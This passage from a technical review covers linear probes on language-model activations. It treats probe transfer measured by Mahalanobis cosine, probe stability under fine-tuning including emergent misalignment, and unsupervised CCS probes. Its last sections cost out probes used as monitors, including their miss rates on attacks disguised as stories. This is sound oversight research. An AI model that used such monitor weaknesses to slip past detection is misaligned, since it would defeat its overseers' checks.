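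*Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, published four months later by some of the same researchers, extends the test to other layers, models and concepts. The new concepts are gender and a mixture of standard language tasks such as sentiment and topic classification. The researchers split each new dataset in half, using one half to train v and compute C, and the other to measure the AUROC of w.

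| Concept | Model and layer | R², Mahalanobis cosine | R², ordinary cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | Llama 3.3 70B, layer 33 | 0.98 | 0.44 |
| Truth | Llama 3.3 70B, layers 20, 50 and 65 | 0.96–0.99 | 0.42–0.63 |
| Truth | Llama 3.1 8B, middle layer | 0.94 | 0.53 |
| Truth | Qwen 2.5 7B, middle layer | 0.99 | 0.66 |
| Gender | Llama 3.3 70B, layer 33 | 0.98 | 0.72 |
| Standard language tasks | Llama 3.3 70B, layer 33 | 0.94 | 0.06 |

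Standardising each coordinate does not replace using the full covariance. When C included only the variance of each coordinate, and not the covariances between coordinates, R² fell to 0.44 for truth and 0.002 for the standard language tasks.

### Deriving the link with AUROC

The near-straight line follows from a short calculation. Assume that the new dataset has equally many positive and negative examples and that a probe's scores are Gaussian within each class. Let δ be the difference between the class means and S the average within-class covariance. The signal-to-noise ratio of probe w on the new data is the distance between the mean scores of the two classes, in standard deviations:

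s = w·δ / √(wᵀSw)

1. **AUROC.** Draw one positive and one negative example at random and subtract their scores. The difference is Gaussian with mean w·δ and variance 2wᵀSw. AUROC is the probability that it is above zero, which is Φ(s/√2), where Φ is the cumulative probability of a standard Gaussian.
2. **Total covariance.** The class means lie δ/2 on either side of the overall mean, which adds δδᵀ/4 to the within-class covariance, so C = S + δδᵀ/4.
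3. **The reference probe.** Take v to be Fisher's discriminant for the new data, S⁻¹δ. Its own signal-to-noise ratio, z = √(δᵀS⁻¹δ), is the highest that any direction can reach.
4. **The three products in M.** Write q for wᵀSw. Substituting C and v gives wᵀCv = s√q(1 + z²/4), wᵀCw = q(1 + s²/4) and vᵀCv = z²(1 + z²/4).

Dividing the first product by the square root of the other two gives

M = (s/z) · √((1 + z²/4) / (1 + s²/4))

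As z grows, this tends to s/√(4 + s²). AUROC and M then both depend on s alone:

| s | AUROC, Φ(s/√2) | M, s/√(4 + s²) | Rise in AUROC per unit of M since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0 | |
| 1 | 0.760 | 0.447 | 0.58 |
| 2 | 0.921 | 0.707 | 0.62 |
| 4 | 0.998 | 0.894 | 0.41 |

Both quantities rise steeply at first and then level off at a similar rate, so plotting one against the other gives almost a straight line, which bends only when AUROC is close to 1.

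The calculation also makes the R² of 0.98 less remarkable. The formula s/√(4 + s²) is the standard correlation between a score and a balanced yes-or-no label. In every dataset tested, z was above 20 on the half used to train v, so v's scores on that half correlated with the labels at 0.995 or more. M was therefore nearly equal to the correlation between the old probe's scores and the labels on one half of the new dataset, and it was used to predict the same probe's performance on the other half.

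Overfitting probably explains such large values of z. A true z of 20 would mean an AUROC indistinguishable from 1, and one of the language tasks has only 552 examples in 8,192 dimensions. Computing C from examples that neither probe was trained on would give a stricter comparison.

### Where the relationship breaks down

*Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity* identifies four conditions under which the straight line fails:

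- **The wrong covariance.** With the within-class covariance S in place of C, M becomes s/z, which does not level off as AUROC does. R² on the truth data falls from 0.98 to 0.83.
- **A mean-difference probe as the reference.** The derivation needs v to be close to Fisher's discriminant, as logistic probes are in these data. With mean differences, R² falls to 0.79.
- **Classes that overlap heavily.** When z is small, the slope of the line depends on z, so each dataset has its own line. In simulations with z between 0.1 and 2, a single line had an R² of 0.67.
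- **Unequal classes.** If a share π of the examples is positive, the 1/4 in the formulas becomes π(1 − π), and the line gets steeper as the classes become less equal. In simulations in which π ranged from 0.5 down to 0.004, R² was 0.84.

The second condition is a problem for anyone choosing a direction for its stability, because the mean difference was the most reproducible estimator in the studies of sentiment and of image concepts. One can still use M to check whether two mean differences rank examples alike, but it is less reliable for judging how well either would classify them.

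The method also requires labelled data from the new domain to train v. Anyone who has that data can measure the old probe's AUROC on it directly. M is therefore more useful for explaining why some probes transfer than for predicting transfer to a domain without labels. *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity* suggests that future work could obtain v without labels.

### Changing the model

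A direction can also become outdated when the model changes. A fine-tuned model starts from the original's weights, so its directions can be compared directly with the original's, unlike those of separately trained networks, which have no common coordinates. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B to speak as characters such as Charles Darwin, using 300 in-character answers for each, and refitted a truth probe on every fine-tuned model. At layer 30, the cosine similarity between the new probes and the original averaged about 0.97 over 30 characters, and the new probes were all about 96% accurate.

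Every refit used the same true and false statements as the original probe. This is the right way to isolate the effect of fine-tuning, but the probes therefore share much of their sampling error. A probe fitted to the fine-tuned model with different statements might agree much less with the original.

Other layers and other kinds of training gave lower values. Open Character Training is a longer procedure that trains the model on a written description of a character's outlook. Emergent misalignment is broadly harmful behaviour that can appear after training on bad examples from one narrow area, here medical advice.

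| Training | Model and layer | Cosine with the original probe |
|---|---|---|
| Character answers | Llama 3.3 70B, layer 30 | 0.97 |
| Character answers | Llama 3.3 70B, layer 56 | 0.82 |
| Open Character Training | Llama 3.3 70B, layer 56 | 0.40 |
| Bad medical advice | Llama 3.3 70B, layer 56 | 0.58 |
| Bad medical advice | Qwen 3 8B, layer 24 | 0.49 |
| Bad medical advice | Qwen 2.5 14B, layer 32 | 0.35 |

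Sturgeon and colleagues contrast the 0.97 for role-play with the 0.58 for emergent misalignment, but these values come from different layers. At layer 56, role-play still scores higher, at 0.82 against 0.58, but the gap is 0.24 rather than 0.39.

The original direction can remain useful after a large rotation. Sturgeon and colleagues measured how far Open Character Training moved false claims toward the model's true statements, and compared claims the character would have believed with claims it would have rejected. On a scale where false statements average 0 and true ones 1, the difference between the two groups was 0.20 with the refitted probe and 0.04 with the original one. When they kept the original direction but reset the scale using the new model's true and false statements, the difference was 0.39. The change was therefore still measurable along the original direction, even though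 its cosine with the new one was only 0.40, and the 0.04 came mainly from an outdated scale. The raw cosine may exaggerate the disagreement here for the same reason as between subject areas, and Sturgeon and colleagues do not report a covariance-weighted one.

Fine-tuning can also change how directions within a model relate. Ying and colleagues compared the original Llama models with their chat versions, which were trained further to follow instructions. Probes trained on definitional, empirical, logical and fictional truth had an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophantic lying in the original 70-billion-parameter model and 0.62 in its chat version. Ying and colleagues suggest that this separation between sycophantic lying and the other types of truth may help explain why chat models are more sycophantic. In the Qwen models, however, the probe directions moved apart in this way only when the probes had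 a much stronger penalty, so part of the effect depends on how the probe is fitted.

### Probes trained without labels

Contrast-consistent search (CCS), introduced by Burns and colleagues, finds a truth direction without labels. It uses pairs of statements of which exactly one is true, such as a question followed by "Yes" and the same question followed by "No". The probe gives the two versions probabilities p⁺ and p⁻, and training minimises

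(p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

averaged over the pairs. The first term requires the probabilities to add up to 1. The second discourages the probe from answering 0.5 to everything.

CCS can reach different solutions from different random starting weights, whereas a ridge-logistic probe has a single best solution. In *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, Schouten and Bloem (2025) trained CCS from 30 random starts on each of nine datasets. They used layer 16 of Llama 2 7B and a version of the second term of the CCS loss that treats true and false alike. The table shows the mean and standard deviation of accuracy across the starts for six of the datasets, with representations taken at the answer token.

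| Dataset | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Locations of cities | 99% ± 0 |
| Spanish–English translations | 99% ± 0 |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 87% ± 0 |
| EntailmentBank | 79% ± 10 |
| SNLI (does one sentence follow from another?) | 71% ± 14 |
| RTE (the same kind of question) | 54% ± 6 |

Changing the starting weights while keeping the data, model and layer fixed made no visible difference on the first three datasets but a large one on EntailmentBank and SNLI. Resampling the data could only add to this variation. These figures don't include cosines between the 30 probes, so they don't show how much the directions differed.

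Schouten and Bloem traced part of the problem to the second term. Removing it cut accuracy on cities from 99% to 70%, while removing the first term lowered it only to 98%. They found that the second term both rules out answers of 0.5 and pulls the probe toward directions in which the activations vary a lot. In these datasets, the yes-or-no contrast is often one of those directions. A direction with almost no variance satisfies the first term trivially, because all its scores are close to zero.

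They therefore look for a direction along which the sum of the two representations in a pair is small relative to the representations themselves. This is an eigenproblem, which standard linear algebra solves exactly, so there are no starting weights to vary. On the five datasets where CCS worked reliably at the answer token, the new method came within two percentage points of the median CCS accuracy. The eigenvalues also help explain why CCS was erratic on other datasets. Those datasets did not isolate a single contrast, so CCS could find any of several directions. An exact solution always returns the same direction for the same data, but that direction may not be the one for truth.

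Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2026), in *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, tested a different kind of stability, namely whether CCS scores stay consistent when a statement is negated or reworded. They used pairs of harmful and safe statements with 16 language models. One of their measures, the contradiction index, is high when the probe accepts both statements in a pair or rejects both:

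CI = p(safe, Yes) · p(harmful, Yes) + p(safe, No) · p(harmful, No)

If the probe gives "Yes" a probability of 0.92 after the safe statement and 0.14 after the harmful one, with the remaining probability going to "No" in each case, the index is 0.20. If the "Yes" probabilities are instead 0.85 and 0.88, the index is 0.77.

In models with at least 2 billion parameters, adding reworded pairs to those made by negation changed the index by only 0.073 on average. Replacing "not" with the meaningless string "ttt" changed it by 0.322, which suggests the probes respond to the negation itself and not just to an extra word. But Sadiekh and colleagues included only layers where CCS separated harmful from safe statements with at least 62.5% accuracy, and checking this requires labels. They also averaged ten training runs for each probe, so their figures cannot show the sensitivity to starting weights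 that Schouten and Bloem found.

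## Probing every layer of an 80-layer language model: what it costs

Many of the checks in the preceding sections require refitting a probe dozens of times, often at every layer. The evaluation-awareness study by Nguyen and colleagues computed 480 mean-difference directions, one for each of six datasets at each of the 80 layers of Llama 3.3 70B. They report using about 40 GPU-hours on an H200 for the whole study, including steering tests on 1,000 questions. Computing the directions probably took only a small part of that time, because running the model once on a prompt produces its representations at all 80 layers.

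Probing every layer requires computing resources to run the model on the texts, store the representations, fit the probes, and apply the finished probes to new text. The budget below is for 10,000 texts of 200 tokens each and a model with the dimensions of Llama 3.3 70B.

### Running the model

McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, estimate the number of operations a model needs to read a text of S tokens as

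2NS + 2mdS²

where N is the number of parameters, m the number of layers and d the number of entries in a representation. The term 2NS counts one multiplication and one addition per parameter and token. The term 2mdS² is for attention, in which the model relates each token to the others. For the 70B model, 2NS is 1.4 × 10¹¹ operations per token, and at 200 tokens attention adds only 0.2%.

The 10,000 texts contain 2 million tokens, so processing them takes about 2.8 × 10¹⁷ operations. This takes about 12 minutes on hardware that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, about 40% of an H200's peak rate. The estimate assumes that the model processes the texts in batches and generates no text. Probing a model's own answers takes longer, because the model generates tokens one at a time.

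Probing more layers does not add to the model's running time, although a researcher who needs only the first 40 layers can stop each run halfway. Testing a direction's stability under dataset shift does add to it, because the texts change. With Noël's twelve framings, the model has to process every text twelve times, which would take at least 2.3 hours here. Comparing the 36 pairs of framings needs no further runs, since each framing's average can be reused in all six of its pairs. Testing stability under resampling needs no further runs either. It mainly takes extra fits, which can all use the same stored representations.

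### Storing the representations

At two bytes per number, one token's representations at all layers take 80 × 8,192 × 2 bytes, or 1.31 MB. The table gives the totals for the 10,000 texts.

| Representations kept | All 80 layers | Every fifth layer | One layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last token of each text | 13 GB | 2.6 GB | 0.16 GB |
| All 200 tokens | 2,600 GB | 520 GB | 33 GB |

Averaging the activations over each text's tokens before saving them takes no more space than saving only the last token's activations. However, the researcher has to choose the averaging method in advance and run the model again to try another.

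Disk space is cheap. McKenzie and colleagues stored 413.69 GB of datasets and representations for less than $10 a month, and at that rate the 2,600 GB in the table would cost at most $63 a month. Moving the data is harder, because training a logistic probe takes many passes through all of it, and 2,600 GB does not fit in an ordinary machine's memory.

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Some of these prompts are about a million tokens long, and even one layer's activations for them did not fit in the memory of the researchers' accelerators. Loading the data in pieces meant that training took 22 times the computing resources needed for short prompts. With Llama's 8,192 numbers per token, the activations for one million-token prompt would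 take up 16 GB at one layer and 1.3 TB at all 80.

Training only on short prompts takes less computation but can produce a probe that fails on long ones. Kramár and colleagues tested an attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token. It missed 88% of the attacks hidden in long prompts when trained only on short prompts, and 1.3% when the training data included long ones. They also tested a version that scores every window of ten consecutive tokens and keeps the highest score, so that a short request is not lost in an average over a million tokens. Trained only on short prompts, this version missed 3% of the attacks in long ones.

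A mean difference can be computed without storing the individual representations, by keeping a running total for each class at each layer. These totals come to 1.3 million numbers, or about 5 MB at four bytes each. Keeping separate totals for 20 blocks of texts takes about 100 MB and makes it possible to compute split-half agreement by randomly assigning the blocks to halves. Fisher's discriminant also needs the within-class covariance, which takes 268 MB per layer, or 21 GB for all 80.

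### How the fits multiply

Computing a mean difference takes one pass through the data, while each iteration of logistic regression takes about 4nd operations for n texts. The table's figures are based on last-token representations, 100 iterations per fit and a processor core that performs 10¹⁰ operations per second.

| Work | Fits | Operations | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running the model | none | 2.8 × 10¹⁷ | 12 minutes on a GPU |
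| Mean differences, 80 layers | 80 | 6.6 × 10⁹ | 1 second on one core |
| Logistic probes, 80 layers, one penalty | 80 | 2.6 × 10¹² | 4 minutes on one core |
| The same with 100 penalties | 8,000 | 2.6 × 10¹⁴ | 7 hours on one core |
| The same with 100 penalties and 20 refits, each on 80% of the texts | 160,000 | 4.2 × 10¹⁵ | 5 days on one core |

Running the model takes the most operations in every case. But the GPU in this example is 40,000 times faster than the CPU core, so fitting the probes takes longer than running the model once the researcher searches over penalties. The fits are easy to run in parallel because each is independent of those at other layers and on other resamples. A hundred cores would finish the fits in the last row in a little over an hour. These figures are for one concept, and six datasets of this size would multiply them by six.

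For the accuracy benchmark in their RAPTOR study, Gao and colleagues trained 8,040 RAPTOR probes, one for each combination of 268 layers (across six models), six datasets and five random splits of the data. For each probe, they tried 100 penalties and then did a final fit, which makes about 812,000 fits in total.

Gao and colleagues' stability test covers only three of the models, with 128 layers in total, but it needed more fits. Six datasets give 768 combinations of layer and dataset, and refitting each one 20 times takes 15,360 refits per method. RAPTOR also searches over 100 penalties in every refit, which brings its total to 1.55 million fits. They speed up the search by starting with the strongest penalty and initializing each fit with the previous solution. The mean difference has no penalty to choose, so each of its 15,360 refits only requires computing averages.

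Choosing the penalty once on the full data and keeping it for all 20 refits would reduce the number of fits from 1.55 million to about 92,000. But the stability estimate would leave out variation from choosing a different penalty on each sample, so it could overstate the stability of the whole procedure.

A coarser search also reduces computation. For a comparison across layers, Sadeghi and Becker cut the number of directions in their family from fourteen to six, and the best AUROC at their main layer changed by no more than 0.002. Their family differs from a set of ridge penalties, but the result suggests that a grid of 100 values is finer than accuracy requires. The direction may be more sensitive to the grid than accuracy is.

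Training nonlinear probes from several random seeds multiplies the number of fits. Kramár and colleagues trained each of their probe designs with 100 seeds and kept the one with the lowest validation error. Compared with a typical seed, this lowered the test error by 0.8 percentage points on average and by 0.3 points for the median design. Changing the design had a much larger effect. With a typical seed, the error was 6.4% for a linear probe on averaged tokens and 2.5% for the best design. For a ridge-logistic probe trained to convergence, more seeds add nothing, and the computing time is better used to refit the probe on resampled data.

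### Using mean differences for the sweep

Sweeping the layers takes the least computation when every probe is a mean difference. Noël's main experiments computed 36 mean differences per layer in ten models and took about six GPU-hours on one consumer GPU with 17 GB of memory. Nearly all the computation in such a study goes into running the models. The ten models together have about 20 billion parameters, so a 70-billion-parameter model would need about 3.5 times as many operations as all ten combined to process the same texts. It would also need hardware with enough memory to hold it.

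FastCAV also owes its speed to the mean difference, which Gao and colleagues likewise found to be among the fastest methods per layer. In their benchmark, however, the mean difference was less accurate than RAPTOR, averaging 82.7% over all models and datasets at each method's best layer, compared with RAPTOR's 86.6%. The gap depends on the concept. In Llama 3.1 70B, the mean difference scored 99.3% and RAPTOR 99.9% on statements about cities, but on CounterFact, a set of true and false factual statements, they scored 83.4% and 90.9%.

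In the stability test, median agreement was 0.99 for the mean difference and 0.90 for RAPTOR, although under this protocol a mean difference scores about 0.80 even with random labels. Mean differences are still a sensible choice for a first sweep whose directions need to be reproducible. A layer that scores poorly in the sweep may contain information that a trained probe could find. Training probes at a few layers, including some where the mean difference did badly, would show how much the sweep had missed.

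### Sampling the layers

Ying and colleagues saved computation and storage in their truth study by keeping representations from only every fifth layer of their 70-billion-parameter models and every second layer of their 14-billion-parameter ones. They then compared three kinds of probe and three ways of combining tokens, and chose logistic regression on averaged tokens at layer 33. Trying all nine combinations with five-fold cross-validation takes 720 fits per dataset for 16 layers and 3,600 for 80. The model still has to run up to the deepest sampled layer, so the savings come from storing fewer representations and fitting fewer probes.

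Sadeghi and Becker's comparison of ten depths suggests that such a sample loses little accuracy. From three-eighths of the way through the network onward, AUROC varied by at most 0.04 for each concept and model. It was lower in the early layers; for questions Gemma could not answer, it was 0.650 at one-eighth of the depth and 0.937 halfway through.

Steering depends much more on the layer. The table shows results for truthfulness, where the mean difference's steering effect is the change in the log-likelihood gap.

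| Depth | AUROC, Llama | Steering effect, Llama | AUROC, Gemma | Steering effect, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5/16 | 0.946 | 0.455 | 0.927 | 0.246 |
| 6/16 | 0.958 | 0.427 | 0.947 | 0.368 |
| 7/16 | 0.960 | 0.333 | 0.968 | 0.561 |
| 8/16 | 0.959 | 0.194 | 0.971 | 0.381 |
| 9/16 | 0.952 | 0.117 | 0.964 | 0.046 |
| 10/16 | 0.948 | 0.065 | 0.959 | 0.047 |

The depths in the table are one-sixteenth of the network apart, or five layers in an 80-layer model. In Gemma, AUROC falls by only 0.007 between 8/16 and 9/16 of the depth, but the steering effect falls to about an eighth of its value. Someone who samples every fifth layer and picks the one with the best probe could easily miss the layers where steering works. Part of the decline could be due to the pushes' side effects, which may differ between depths even though the pushes for each model have the same length relative to the representation.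 The pattern also depends on the concept. For sentiment, steering remained effective in the late layers of all three models.

These models have 8 to 12 billion parameters, and there is less evidence for an 80-layer model. McKenzie and colleagues probed Llama 3.3 70B for conversations in which a mistake could do serious harm. Cross-validated accuracy rose until layer 30 and then declined slowly. In the same model, Nguyen and colleagues' probes reached their highest AUROC at layer 23 or 24 on the four datasets, out of six, where they did best. A sweep that began at layer 30 would have missed those layers, while one that took every fifth layer from the start would have come within two layers of them. The best layer often changes when the data are resampled, so a sweep can at most identify a range of good layers.

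Probes can be accurate over a range of layers while their directions are more stable at some of those layers than at others. For film-review sentiment in a 64-layer Qwen model, the agreement between RAPTOR's refits was 1.00 at the most stable layer but averaged 0.80 over all layers. A researcher who measures accuracy at a sample of layers still has to measure stability at the layer chosen for use.

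### Running finished probes as monitors

A finished probe takes very little computation to run on text that the model is already processing. Applying one linear direction to a token takes 8,192 multiplications and about as many additions. Running all 480 of Nguyen and colleagues' directions on every token would add less than 0.01% to the 70B model's own computation.

McKenzie and colleagues compared probes with language models that read the same conversation and classify it. Their attention probe had about the same AUROC as classifiers with 8 to 12 billion parameters, and they estimate that it takes about a million times fewer operations. This estimate assumes that the 70B model is already processing the conversation, so getting its representations takes no extra operations. Otherwise, getting them at layer 31 would mean running almost two-fifths of the model, which takes more than three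 times as many operations as running a complete 8-billion-parameter classifier.

The million-fold saving also excludes training. Training a probe on stored representations took up to two hours on an A100 GPU, and fine-tuning the 8-billion-parameter classifier took about two hours on a faster H100. The saving therefore comes from running the probe, and it grows with the amount of text monitored. The probe was also weaker when false alarms had to be rare. With 1% of harmless conversations flagged, it caught 43% of the high-stakes ones, while the best language model caught 55%.

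Using the probe for clear cases and sending only the uncertain ones to a language model can keep most of the savings in computation. McKenzie and colleagues found that such a combination typically matched a language model's performance with a third to a half of the computation.

Kramár and colleagues estimate that running their Gemini probes costs less than one ten-thousandth as much as running a language model, again because the representations already exist. They compared methods by a weighted error rate in which a false alarm on ordinary traffic counts ten times as much as a missed attack. The probe they selected had an error of 2.64%, against 2.04% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 3.71% for the smaller Flash Lite. It missed 42% of attacks disguised as stories, about twice as many as Flash. Combining the probe with Flash gave a lower error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, although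 the error bars are wide and mostly overlap. The work informed Google DeepMind's use of probes in the public version of Gemini.
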